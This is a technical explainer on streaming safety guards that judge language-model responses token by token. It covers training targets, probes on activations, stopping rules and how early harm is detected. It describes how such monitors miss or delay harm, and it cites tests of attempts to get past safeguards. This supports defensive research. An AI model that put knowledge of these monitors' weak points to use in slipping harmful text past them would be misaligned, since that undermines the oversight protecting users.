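With standard training, BERT got 97.9% of its labels right on complete sentences, but only 30% of its partial outputs agreed with its final ones. Letting it see two more words before choosing each label didn't help, which suggests that much of the problem was that BERT had never seen incomplete sentences in training. Training it on truncated sentences raised the agreement to 93% and lowered accuracy on complete sentences by only 0.2 percentage points.

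Classifying reviews is closer to a guard's task, since a guard also gives one verdict on a whole text. Truncated training helped less on this task, and accuracy on complete reviews fell from 93.8% to 92.5%. One would expect this if part of the uncertainty lies in the text itself, since no training method can reveal whether a review that starts with praise will end with a complaint.

Madureira and Schlangen also had the language model GPT-2 write an ending for each prefix before giving it to BERT. The invented endings had almost nothing in common with the real ones, yet they raised relative correctness in tagging from 0.30 to 0.90, apparently because the input mainly had to look like a full sentence. Across the models, invented endings made classification worse, probably because classification depends more on the ending's content. A single invented ending doesn't reliably predict how a text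 will turn out, which is why future-risk scores average over many.

A model can also do well on these measures simply because it can't change its answers. One of the smaller models, a plain LSTM, reads from left to right and never revises a tag, so its edit overhead in tagging was 0 and its relative correctness was 1. But on a task that involves working out who did what to whom, its F1 was only 52%, compared with 89% for BERT. Similarly, a guard whose verdicts never change may still be inaccurate.

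### Choosing when to revise

Starting over after every word takes a lot of computation. A guard that rereads everything so far at each token of a 500-token response processes 1 + 2 + ... + 500 = 125,250 tokens. Most of that work may be unnecessary. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2023) cites a result in which only about a quarter of such recomputations changed any earlier output.

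That result comes from *TAPIR* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2023), which presents a system built to revise its labels only when necessary. A fast model labels each word as it arrives. A controller then either keeps that label or runs a slower model that relabels the whole text so far. In "the alert citizens", for example, the fast model might label "alert" as a noun. When "citizens" arrives, the controller triggers a revision and "alert" becomes an adjective. To train the controller, the researchers ran another model on longer and longer prefixes and noted the words at which its earlier labels changed.

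TAPIR was about 4.5 times as fast as a model that started over at every word, and its partial outputs were more stable, but it scored about 1% to 4% lower on complete sentences. Raising the threshold for revisions made the partial outputs even more stable but the final ones less accurate. According to the paper, a short fixed delay isn't enough because it helps with the current word but can't correct an earlier mistake when the decisive word comes much later, as can happen in a garden-path sentence.

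### What language models keep from a first reading

Unlike BERT, which rereads the text, the models behind most current chatbots compute an internal representation of each token from that token and the ones before it. *From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction* (2026) explains that this representation stays the same when new tokens arrive. So when such a model reaches "ran", its representation of "the deer" is still the one it computed when the deer looked like the object of "hunted". Only the representations of "ran" and the words after it can reflect the correction.

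Language models seem to commit less firmly to one reading than people do. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found that internal features for both readings of a garden-path sentence were active at the same time, though most of the active features matched one reading. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that models assign the decisive word a lower probability in a garden-path sentence than in a clear one, but that the difference is too small to account for how much human readers slow down.

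A model's first reading of a sentence still affects how it interprets later text, even after the rest of the sentence has ruled that reading out. Ding gave 24 models garden-path sentences, each followed by the start of an unrelated sentence such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured how strongly the models treated "the baby" as the object of "washed". Ding used comparison sentences with other verbs and punctuation to separate the effect of the misreading from that of a missing comma. The misreading made the models favor an object, and its effect was about three quarters as large as that of a first sentence in which the noun really was an object. When Ding replaced the models' internal representations of "the deer", the misread noun in a garden-path sentence, almost all of the effect disappeared in the two largest models tested this way, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters.

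Similarly, when a text stated a factual value and later corrected it, the old value still influenced the predictions of eight out of nine models.

This could affect guards that use such a model or read its activations. If a response quotes a threat and then condemns it, the guard's representation of the quotation was formed before the condemnation and might keep the harm score too high. Ding measured predictions about grammar and facts, not safety verdicts, so this possibility still needs to be tested in guards.

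### Where the comparison breaks down

A completion engine can prove that an unfinished program still has a valid ending because the language definition specifies which programs are valid. No such definition exists for harmful text such as incitement or dangerous medical advice. Grammars can help with the parts of a policy that concern form, such as forbidden database commands or text in the format of a credit card number, but they can't be used to determine whether a valid program is meant to back up files or steal them.

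The other difference is that a parser can revise its output, while a guard often can't undo an action it has taken. Kahardipraja and colleagues left classification out of their experiments because revising a label is trivial. The model just gives a new one after the next word. A guard can change its score just as easily, but by then it may already have released the text or ended the response.

The usual measures can therefore make a guard look much better than it is. Suppose a guard checks a harmless response 20 times and gives the wrong verdict only at the third check. If the response continues, 19 of the 20 partial verdicts agree with the final one, for a relative correctness of 0.95. But if the guard stops the response at the first flag, the user loses the answer. These errors are hard to find afterwards because a response that was cut off has no final verdict to compare with. To count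 them, developers need tests in which the model keeps writing after a flag.

A guard that holds text back before releasing it can revise its early judgments to some extent, as a parser can. But a short delay won't help with a satire that becomes recognizable only in its last paragraph, just as it doesn't help with a garden-path sentence when the word that resolves it comes late.

Madureira and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat the labels of the finished sentence as the right answer for every prefix. They call this somewhat unfair, because a prefix can have several valid readings and the model has not yet seen the words it needs to choose between them. Tests of guards can be unfair in the same way. If a response turns harmful in its tenth sentence, a test that applies the final label to every prefix marks a guard wrong for calling the first sentence harmless.

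## How are classifiers trained to judge partial responses?

BERT's labels for partial sentences became much more stable after Madureira and Schlangen trained it on sentences cut off at random points. Safety classifiers need similar training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete responses only. It flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it judged each one once, at the end, and 36.8% when it judged every prefix, even though a response needed ten flagged tokens to count as flagged. They also trained a classifier of the same size for partial text, which flagged 2.3%.

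Most safety datasets have one label per response, but a streaming guard needs a training target at every token. A 200-token response labeled "harmful" needs 200 targets, and the label doesn't show where the harm begins.

### What a guard learns from its targets

Most streaming guards consist of a language model with a small extra output layer. At token t, the model has turned the prompt and the prefix into a list of numbers, h_t. The extra layer multiplies these by learned weights w and adds a constant b, which gives a number called the logit, z_t. A second step turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

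z_t = w · h_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, and negative logits to lower scores. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which compares the score with a target y_t:

loss_t = −y_t × log(p_t) − (1 − y_t) × log(1 − p_t)

If the same prefix occurs many times in the training data with different targets, the average loss is lowest when the score equals the average target. For example, a prefix whose target is 1 in three cases and 0 in seven should get a score of 0.3. The score a guard learns to give a harmless opening therefore depends on that opening's targets across the whole dataset.

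Suppose a support chatbot's policy forbids it to reveal customers' passwords. A stranger asks for one, and the chatbot replies, "Thanks for waiting. The customer chose the password tulip42." Nothing harmful appears before the last word. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

### The final label at every token

The simplest solution is to copy the response's label to every token, so all nine words of the example, including "Thanks", get the target 1. According to Kavumba et al., Sharma et al. used this scheme in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to train Anthropic's first streaming guard of this kind. Kavumba et al. object that the scheme marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response.

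The same words can open both harmful responses, where they get the target 1, and harmless ones, where they get the target 0. If half of the training responses that start with "Thanks for waiting" are harmful, the classifier learns a score of 0.5 for that opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's first system, makes this point and treats the 0.5 as an error because the opening is harmless.

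A score of 0.5 would be a correct forecast for that dataset. Each final label records how one response with this prefix turned out, so the average label is the future-risk score for the responses in the training data. But training data contain a much larger share of harmful responses than real traffic does. About 44% of the responses in Li and colleagues' dataset are harmful. A guard that learned a score of 0.44 for a polite opening would greatly overestimate the risk on a service where one response in a thousand is harmful.

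The final label is also a noisy target. If a prefix has a 0.2 probability of leading to a harmful response, its label is still either 1 or 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.4. Most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once in a dataset, so the guard has to estimate this probability by averaging over similar prefixes.

### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues built the FineHarm dataset to give classifiers a training label for every word. A language model split each response into sentences and labeled each sentence harmful or harmless. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it contained at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it contained none. Within harmful sentences, they labeled words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful, and words such as "the" and "for" harmless.

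They had tried two other ways to find the harmful words. The first compared how likely a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it were to write each word. In the second, a language model deleted as few words as possible to make the text harmless. Guards trained on these labels reached average F1 scores of 89.9% and 92.8% respectively, while those trained on labels from the rule about word types reached 97.9%. These scores measure verdicts on whole responses, so they don't show that the word labels are right. The *SingProbe Technical Report* inspected the labels by hand and found substantial noise, partly because harm often lies in how words combine.

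In the example, every word in "Thanks for waiting" has a target of 0, but "customer", "chose", "password" and "tulip42" all have a target of 1. When the guard reaches "customer", it hasn't yet read the part that makes the sentence harmful. To match the target, it has to learn to predict how the sentence will end.

Li and colleagues combine three losses:

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_response + β × L_consistency

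L_token compares the score of each token with its target. L_response trains a second output layer, which reads the representation of the last token and predicts the label of the whole response. The researchers remove this layer after training. L_consistency ties the two predictions together. If r is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest token score, then

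L_consistency = −log(1 − r + r × m)

This loss is large when the guard rates the response as harmful but doesn't rate any single token as harmful. With r = 0.9 and m = 0.2, it is 1.27, and raising m to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. The loss is only 0.01 when the guard rates the response as harmless (r = 0.1) but gives one token a score of 0.9. The consistency loss therefore mainly discourages misses, and L_token has to discourage false alarms.

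The results fit this reading. The researchers trained guards of three sizes with and without the consistency loss. Removing the loss lowered recall on harmful responses by about 5 to 6 percentage points at every size. It also lowered the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 1.1% in the smallest guard and from 2.3% to 0.7% in the largest. In the middle guard, the false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 6.5%, which the formula doesn't explain.

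### Finding the onset

Another approach is to find the onset and set the target to 0 for tokens before it and 1 for the rest. In the example, only "tulip42" gets a 1.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, describes an automatic way to find where harm begins in a response. For each prefix of a harmful response, several language models write possible endings, and a full-response classifier judges the completed responses. A token is a candidate for this starting point if at least 85% of the completions are judged unsafe or "controversial", the team's label for texts that some policies would allow. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human labels.

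A prefix can have a high share of harmful endings before any harm has occurred. For example, "The customer chose the password" might pass the 85% limit even though it reveals nothing. The team therefore has a second language model judge the prefix as it stands and instructs it not to predict what comes next. The onset is the first token that passes both checks.

Each check can correct the other. The judge rejects prefixes that are likely to lead to harmful text but don't contain any yet. The sampled endings can correct the judge when a hateful quotation looks harmful by itself, because if most endings criticize the quotation, fewer than 85% of them will count as harmful.

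The "controversial" label also comes from an automatic procedure. The team trained two classifiers on data with different proportions of safe and unsafe texts, so that one was stricter than the other. They labeled a text "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed about it. An operator can then treat controversial text as safe or unsafe without training a new guard.

Dataset builders who generate the responses themselves can choose the onset of harm instead of estimating it. Lenin and colleagues did this for their second set of training data, in which many responses turn harmful partway through. They record the onset as a character position, and their loss gives extra weight to the tokens near it, where the guard has to change its verdict.

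Onset labels mark a harmless opening as harmless, no matter how likely it is to lead to harm, so they train a guard to judge whether the prefix is already harmful. A guard that learned these labels perfectly would give "The customer chose the password" a score of 0 and react only to the password itself. That would be too late to keep the password from the user unless the system checked each word before releasing it.

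### Averaging over possible endings

Kavumba and colleagues also sample endings, but they use the average verdict as the target instead of looking for an onset. This average estimates the future-risk score. For each prefix they select, four models write four endings each, and a full-response classifier judges all sixteen. At the last token, the target is the response's dataset label. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, which works equally well with a fractional target such as 0.8.

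Averaging the labels of sixteen endings gives a much steadier target than using one label. If the true risk is 0.2 and the endings are independent, the standard deviation of the target falls from 0.4 to 0.1. More endings would reduce it further but wouldn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

The table shows each scheme's targets for the example. The future-risk values are invented, and each applies to the last word in its column.

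| | "Thanks for waiting." | "The customer chose" | "the password" | "tulip42." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final label | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Harmful words | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Onset | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Future risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

Training targets based on the final label and those based on the onset of harm differ only on the text before the onset, so they are identical for a response that is harmful from its first word. The *SingProbe Technical Report* reports that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so many training sets contain little text on which the targets differ.

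Sampling endings takes a lot of computation. Sampling sixteen at every token of a 500-token response would require 8,000 endings. Kavumba and colleagues therefore sample at every token near the start of long responses and at intervals afterwards. Even this seems to be more than necessary. They also tried sampling after the first token and then only after every eighth, which would take about 1,000 endings for the same response. The guard's average F1 on harmful responses was 81.9%, the same as in their main setup.

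They also tested other ways to combine the sixteen verdicts. Taking the maximum gives the prefix a target of 1 if any ending is harmful, while taking the minimum does so only if all sixteen are. The table compares the resulting guards. The timing figures come from a test in which every response is harmful, and the false alarms come from harmless answers to requests that only sound dangerous.

| Target | Average F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
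|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.9% | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 79.0% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 80.9% | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Using the maximum, minimum or mean of the endings' labels can give the same prefix very different targets. If each ending is harmful with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of sixteen is harmful is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%, so the maximum would nearly always give a target of 1. If the probability is 0.9, all sixteen endings are harmful only 19% of the time, so the minimum would still give a target of 0 in 81% of cases. In runtime verification terms, the maximum roughly indicates whether harm is still possible, and the minimum whether it is certain. The mean reflects how likely harm is. It gave the best average F1, though an operator who cares mainly about avoiding misses might still prefer the maximum.

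### Letting the loss choose the tokens

Cunningham and colleagues avoid both token labels and sampled endings. They train a probe, which reads the activations of the model that is writing the response, using only the label of the whole exchange. Every token gets that label as its target, but the tokens count unequally:

weight_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all positions s)

L = sum of weight_t × loss_t

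This way of turning numbers into weights that add up to 1 is called a softmax. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. If τ is very large, all tokens count equally and the method becomes the final-label scheme. If τ is very small, only the highest-scoring token counts. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

To see the effect, compare the example with a harmless reply that has the same opening: "Thanks for waiting. The customer chose the password reset option." Suppose that a partly trained probe gives the following logits at four points:

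| | "waiting." | "chose" | "password" | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply: logit | −4 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Harmful reply: weight | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| Harmless reply: logit | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Harmless reply: weight | 4.0% | 11.0% | 81.0% | 4.0% |

In the harmful reply, nearly all the weight falls on "tulip42", so the target of 1 for "password" has little effect. In the harmless reply, "password" has the highest score and gets most of the weight, so the target of 0 has a strong effect. If we treat the weights as fixed for one training step, the harmless reply pushes the score for "password" down about 17 times as hard as the harmful reply pushes it up. Over time, the probe learns to score the shared opening as harmless, even though no one has labeled where the harm begins.

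This works only if the opening also occurs in harmless responses. If it occurs only in harmful ones, no harmless example pushes its score down, so the probe can learn to flag it early. The same applies to features of the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues also average each logit with those of the 15 tokens before it during training, so that a single odd token can't dominate the loss. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past a model's safeguards. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither the averaging nor the weights. Each change helped, and the probe that used both did best.

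The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out a risk in using the probe's own scores to set the weights. At the start of training, the scores are mostly noise, and a token that happens to score high gets a large weight for no good reason. SingProbe therefore begins with nearly equal weights and makes them more unequal as the scores spread out:

weight_t is proportional to exp(β × p_t / T)

β = (standard deviation of the scores) / τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

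Here T and τ are constants. If all tokens have the same score, β is 0 and they count equally. Because the formula uses the score p_t instead of the logit, the largest weight can be at most exp(1/T) times the smallest.

To compare training methods, the SingProbe team trained four probes with the same data, design and underlying model. One gave all tokens equal weight, and two others used the team's own versions of the losses from Cunningham and colleagues and from *Kelp*. The table shows the average F1 on eight sets of responses and two averages from three streaming tests. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. For token-level AUC, each item is a single token.

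| Training method | F1, whole responses | AUC, whole responses | AUC, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| *Kelp* | 0.863 | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.873 | 0.989 | 0.948 |

The weighted losses clearly improve on equal weights, especially at locating the harm within a response. The evidence for SingProbe's gradual start is weaker, because its token-level average is only 0.0003 higher than that of the loss it is meant to improve, and it scored lower on two of the three streaming tests. *Kelp*'s method ranks whole responses best but locates harm worst, possibly because it penalizes lowering a score that has risen too early.

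### Features that a classifier already has

*NExT-Guard* presents a method that needs no token labels and no further training of the classifier. It assumes that a full-response classifier must already detect signs of harm as it processes the text, or it couldn't reach a correct verdict at the end. The method then looks for those signs in the classifier's activations.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at any token. Each feature often corresponds to a recognizable concept. For every labeled response, the researchers record the highest value that each feature reaches at any token. They then give feature j a score:

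s_j = (mean in unsafe responses − mean in safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

For example, suppose a feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in unsafe responses, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in safe ones. Its score is (3 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 2. The researchers keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32. While a response is arriving, they multiply each feature's current value by its score, add up the results, and stop the response if the sum passes a threshold.

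In the example, a feature for private data might be active at "tulip42" and inactive at "Thanks". The opening would then get a low score even though it has no label of its own. But the selection uses only the peak value in each response, so it can also pick a feature that becomes active before the harm, if that feature is rare in safe responses.

*NExT-Guard* calls the method training-free because it can use published autoencoders, although the researchers trained one on the guard model for the main experiments. Features from layer 9 of the model gave F1 scores about 20 points lower than features from layer 18, while features from layer 27 did about as well as those from layer 18.

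### Separate text classifiers and probes

A separate text classifier needs only the prompt and the response, so a company can use it with a model it accesses through another company's service. A probe needs the model's internal activations, which normally only the model's operator can read. *NExT-Guard* also reads activations, but from a separate guard model, so its access requirements and running costs are similar to a text classifier's.

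Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers because the model has already computed the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. In the SingProbe team's tests, the probe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%.

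Text classifiers can still be fast enough to keep up with the model's output. Kavumba and colleagues' guards took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is 24% to 97% of the time Llama 3 8B takes to write a token and at most 10% of the time the 70-billion-parameter version takes. Lenin and colleagues' smaller guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it checks 64 responses at once. But a guard like this needs its own computing capacity, whereas a probe needs hardly any.

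Text classifiers are easier than probes to move from one model to another. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so the SingProbe team had to train a version for each of the 29 models it supports. Kavumba and colleagues define their training targets for stretches of text rather than for one model's tokens, so they could reuse the targets to train guards from other model families. A guard built on Gemma 3 1B with reused targets reached an average F1 of 81.3% on harmful responses, compared with 80.2% for the similarly sized Llama guard they had made the targets for.

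A text classifier can be used with different models, but it can't directly observe which model is writing, and this limits it when it has to forecast harm. A probe reads the activations that the model uses to produce its next words, and these may contain information about what that model will write. SingProbe tested whether a probe can forecast harm, using 500 prompts, each followed by the safe beginning of a response. It recorded the probe's score at the end of each beginning and then had the same model write eight continuations. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. So even a probe trained only on whole-response labels can forecast harm to some extent. The test didn't include a text classifier, so it doesn't show whether a probe forecasts harm better than one.

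An operator can also combine a probe with a text classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two logits, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The errors of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why the combination beat either one alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

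### From scores to a stop

A guard that produces a score at every token needs a rule for when to stop the response. The simplest rule stops at the first score above a threshold. It reacts quickly, but a single false flag can end a harmless response. If each token of a harmless response had an independent 0.01% chance of a false flag, this rule would stop 4.9% of harmless 500-token responses.

The Qwen Team's guard requires two flagged tokens in a row. This rule filters out isolated false alarms but not errors that persist across several tokens. Neighboring tokens have similar scores because their prefixes are almost the same, so false alarms are more common than they would be if errors were independent.

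Li and colleagues' rule, Delay-k, stops a response once k tokens have scored above the threshold, whether or not they are next to each other:

stop at token t if (number of flagged tokens up to t) ≥ k

Increasing k raised precision on harmful responses from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers used k = 4 for their main results and suggest that a service for children might choose a smaller k than a customer service chatbot, where interruptions are a bigger concern.

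The count of flagged tokens in Delay-k never goes down, so longer harmless responses are more likely to be stopped. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.2% of the tokens in harmless text, each independently. With k = 4, it would stop about 2% of harmless 500-token responses and 57% of harmless 2,000-token ones. An operator who expects long answers could count only recent flags.

The sliding mean looks at the recent average. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of the last 16 tokens. In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

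new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × current logit

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old tokens lose influence. Both kinds of average suppress spikes but also delay the response to real harm. If harmless tokens have a logit of −4 and harmful ones a logit of 4, a 16-token mean reaches 0 only after eight harmful tokens. This delay matters little for a page of instructions, but the model could have written out an entire password by then.

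Lenin and colleagues designed their two-arm rule to avoid this problem. It stops a response in either of two cases:

- The current token scores at least 0.975.
- The current token and the one before it both score at least 0.70.

A single very high score is enough to stop a short harmful answer, while two moderately high scores can catch a response that becomes harmful more gradually. Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could stop a harmful response of one to three tokens. Rules that need a long run of high scores did well on benchmarks with long harmful responses, but they can't catch very short ones. Such short responses are rare in most tests, so missing them hardly affects the average results.

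The best rule also depends on the labels a guard was trained on. Suppose a guard reproduces its training labels for the password example exactly. If it was trained on FineHarm's word labels, a single threshold stops the reply at "customer", the rule requiring two flags in a row stops it at "chose", and Delay-4 stops it at "tulip42". If it was trained on onset labels, a single threshold or the two-arm rule stops the reply at "tulip42". The rule requiring two flags in a row would need one more token, and by then the password may be on the screen. Delay-4 would never stop the reply.

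## How early can a harmful response be detected?

On standard tests, guards trained for partial text score within about two F1 points of full-response classifiers, and they flag most harmful responses within the first few sentences. Both results depend on the threshold, and a guard that looks fast by one measure can still let a user read a lot of harmful text.

### What full-response classifiers lose on prefixes

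Li and colleagues fine-tuned four classifiers on complete responses from their FineHarm dataset, then compared how each one performed on the finished text and when run after every token. They also trained monitors for partial text, using three of the same base models. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

| Base model | Full-response classifier, finished text | Same classifier, every prefix | Monitor trained for prefixes |
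|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The performance loss on prefixes comes mostly from the false alarms described in the previous section. When the 7B classifier judged every prefix, it caught 98.4% of harmful responses, up from 92.3% on finished text, but only 67.9% of its flags were correct. The researchers tried requiring between one and ten flagged tokens before stopping a response, and ten worked best for three of the four classifiers, so a stricter rule might have reduced the loss.

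The 7B monitor scored higher than the 7B classifier that read the finished text, but that classifier was a weak baseline. The 1.5B classifier, trained on the same data, scored 98.19, slightly higher than any of the monitors, so the 7B comparison doesn't show that reading less helps.

A harder test for a monitor is data unlike its training set. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba's AAIG group, retested the 7B monitor on eight sets of responses. The monitor's F1 was 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 over all eight, with a low of 0.590 on XSTest, which is built around requests that only sound dangerous. Some of this drop comes from harder data and different policies, since the F1 of Qwen's full-response guard also fell, from 0.972 to an average of 0.866. But the monitor's score fell much further, which suggests that it had partly learned the peculiarities of FineHarm.

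### How much the first third reveals

Mishra and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers trained only on complete responses detect harm in partial ones. They fine-tuned five classifiers on the dataset described earlier, in which 3.66% of responses are harmful. They then cut each test response at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and calculated the AUPRC at each length.

After 30% of the text, the classifiers had reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. The best of them, the fine-tuned Llama Guard, rose from about 0.05 on the prompt alone to about 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 at the end. The other four started at 0.38 to 0.51 and finished at 0.65 to 0.71. They reached 55% to 72% of their final scores from the prompt alone, so the prompt explains much of their high percentages at the 30% mark. Llama Guard gained nearly all of its score from the response, so its results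 are better evidence that harm can be detected early in a response.

Small differences along these curves don't mean much, because only about 250 responses in the test set are harmful. The 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard's final score runs from 0.84 to 0.93.

The experiment tested fixed prefixes, not a running monitor, which would check the same response repeatedly and stop at the first flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at each of ten checkpoints. If it flags the same responses every time, a running monitor stops 1% of harmless responses. If the errors are independent, it stops 9.6%. The AUPRC at each length doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how many safe responses a monitor would block, or how much harmful text it would let through before stopping. A running monitor also can't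 schedule a check at 30% of a response, because the response's length isn't known until the model finishes.

These results may underestimate how well the classifiers can detect harm early, because the researchers chose each classifier's threshold on complete responses and kept it for shorter prefixes. At that threshold, Llama Guard flagged almost every exchange when it saw only the prompt. Keeping the same threshold lowers precision and F1 on short prefixes but doesn't affect AUPRC. Training on partial text would probably also improve early detection, as it did for Li and colleagues.

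### On time, late or missed

To find out whether a guard reacts in time, researchers need to know where the harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test set in which human annotators marked the first unsafe or "controversial" sentence in each response. They marked sentences because people rarely agree on the exact token. The team dropped responses on which the annotators still disagreed. Doing so left 813 responses, all harmful, and probably made the set easier than real traffic.

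In nearly 86% of these responses, Qwen's streaming guard raised its first flag inside the marked sentence. Kavumba and colleagues used the same responses to compare that guard with their own, StreamGuard, which forecasts harm. As before, "on time" means by the end of the marked sentence, and the false alarms come from harmless answers to requests that sound dangerous.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
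|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard flagged about 22 more of the 813 responses on time than Qwen's guard and missed about 24 fewer. The advantage is modest but consistent across sizes. Larger versions of StreamGuard didn't flag more responses on time, but they did raise fewer false alarms. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, so these results provide very little evidence about how guards handle harm that starts late.

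Full-response guards are still somewhat more accurate. Averaged over six sets of responses, the F1 on harmful responses was 81.9 for the largest StreamGuard, 80.4 for Qwen's 8B streaming guard and 83.6 for Qwen's 8B full-response guard. StreamGuard's gap to the full-response guard ranged from zero on one set to 3.9 points on another. This gap might be hard to close completely, because Kavumba and colleagues used a Qwen3Guard model to judge the sampled endings that StreamGuard learned from, so StreamGuard has probably picked up some of that model's mistakes.

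### Fewer false alarms mean later detection

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested three guards, including their own, ToRA, on the same 813 responses. The limits in the table are on false alarms, and the delays are in tokens after the onset.

| Guard | Detected, 5% limit | Median delay, 5% limit | Detected, 1% limit | Median delay, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 | about 61% | 17 |
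| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 |

With the stricter limit, all three guards detected fewer harmful responses and took longer to flag the ones they detected. Qwen's guard raised its first flag in the marked sentence in only 43.3% of cases, about half the rate its developers reported. An operator with mostly harmless traffic may well need a limit of 1% or lower, and can expect results closer to these than to the headline figures.

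The delays also exclude harmful responses that were never flagged. At the 1% limit, SingProbe flagged fewer than half of the harmful responses. The median delay over all of them would therefore have no finite value, so the reported 12 tokens can describe only the responses it flagged. A guard can appear faster because it misses the difficult cases.

ToRA is faster for at least two reasons. It stops at a single flagged token, while Qwen's guard needs two in a row. It is also trained with onset labels from a teacher model. In a pilot run without those labels, ToRA detected 85.0% of harmful responses at the 5% limit, slightly more than the final version, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5.

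No guard was best on every test. On SingStreamBench, which includes harmless and harmful responses that begin the same way, SingProbe had an AUC of 98.6, compared with 94.5 for Qwen's guard and 92.8 for ToRA.

### Why the share of tokens read is a poor measure

Many reports express earliness as a share of the response. Li and colleagues' monitor caught about half of the harmful responses in their first 10% of tokens and over 80% in the first 30%. On average, it had read 18% of a response when it stopped it. *PGuard* reports that its guard flagged 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected within the first 10% of tokens. Four invented cases show how little such percentages reveal about a guard's speed:

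| Length of response | Onset | First flag | Share read | Delay after onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | Token 1 | Token 10 | 20% | 9 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | Token 1 | Token 100 | 10% | 99 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | Token 800 | Token 805 | 80.5% | 5 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | Token 800 | Token 100 | 10% | Flag comes 700 tokens early |

The guard with the worst percentage, 80.5%, has the shortest delay. Two flags both come at 10%, but one comes after the user has read 99 tokens of harmful text, and the other comes long before any harm. The earlier warning may be a good forecast or a lucky reaction to a suspicious word.

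The percentage also depends on text that comes after the flag. If a model adds a page of safety advice after a harmful procedure, the response gets longer and the same flag seems earlier. In live use, the percentage can't be calculated for a response that the guard has stopped, because that response has no final length.

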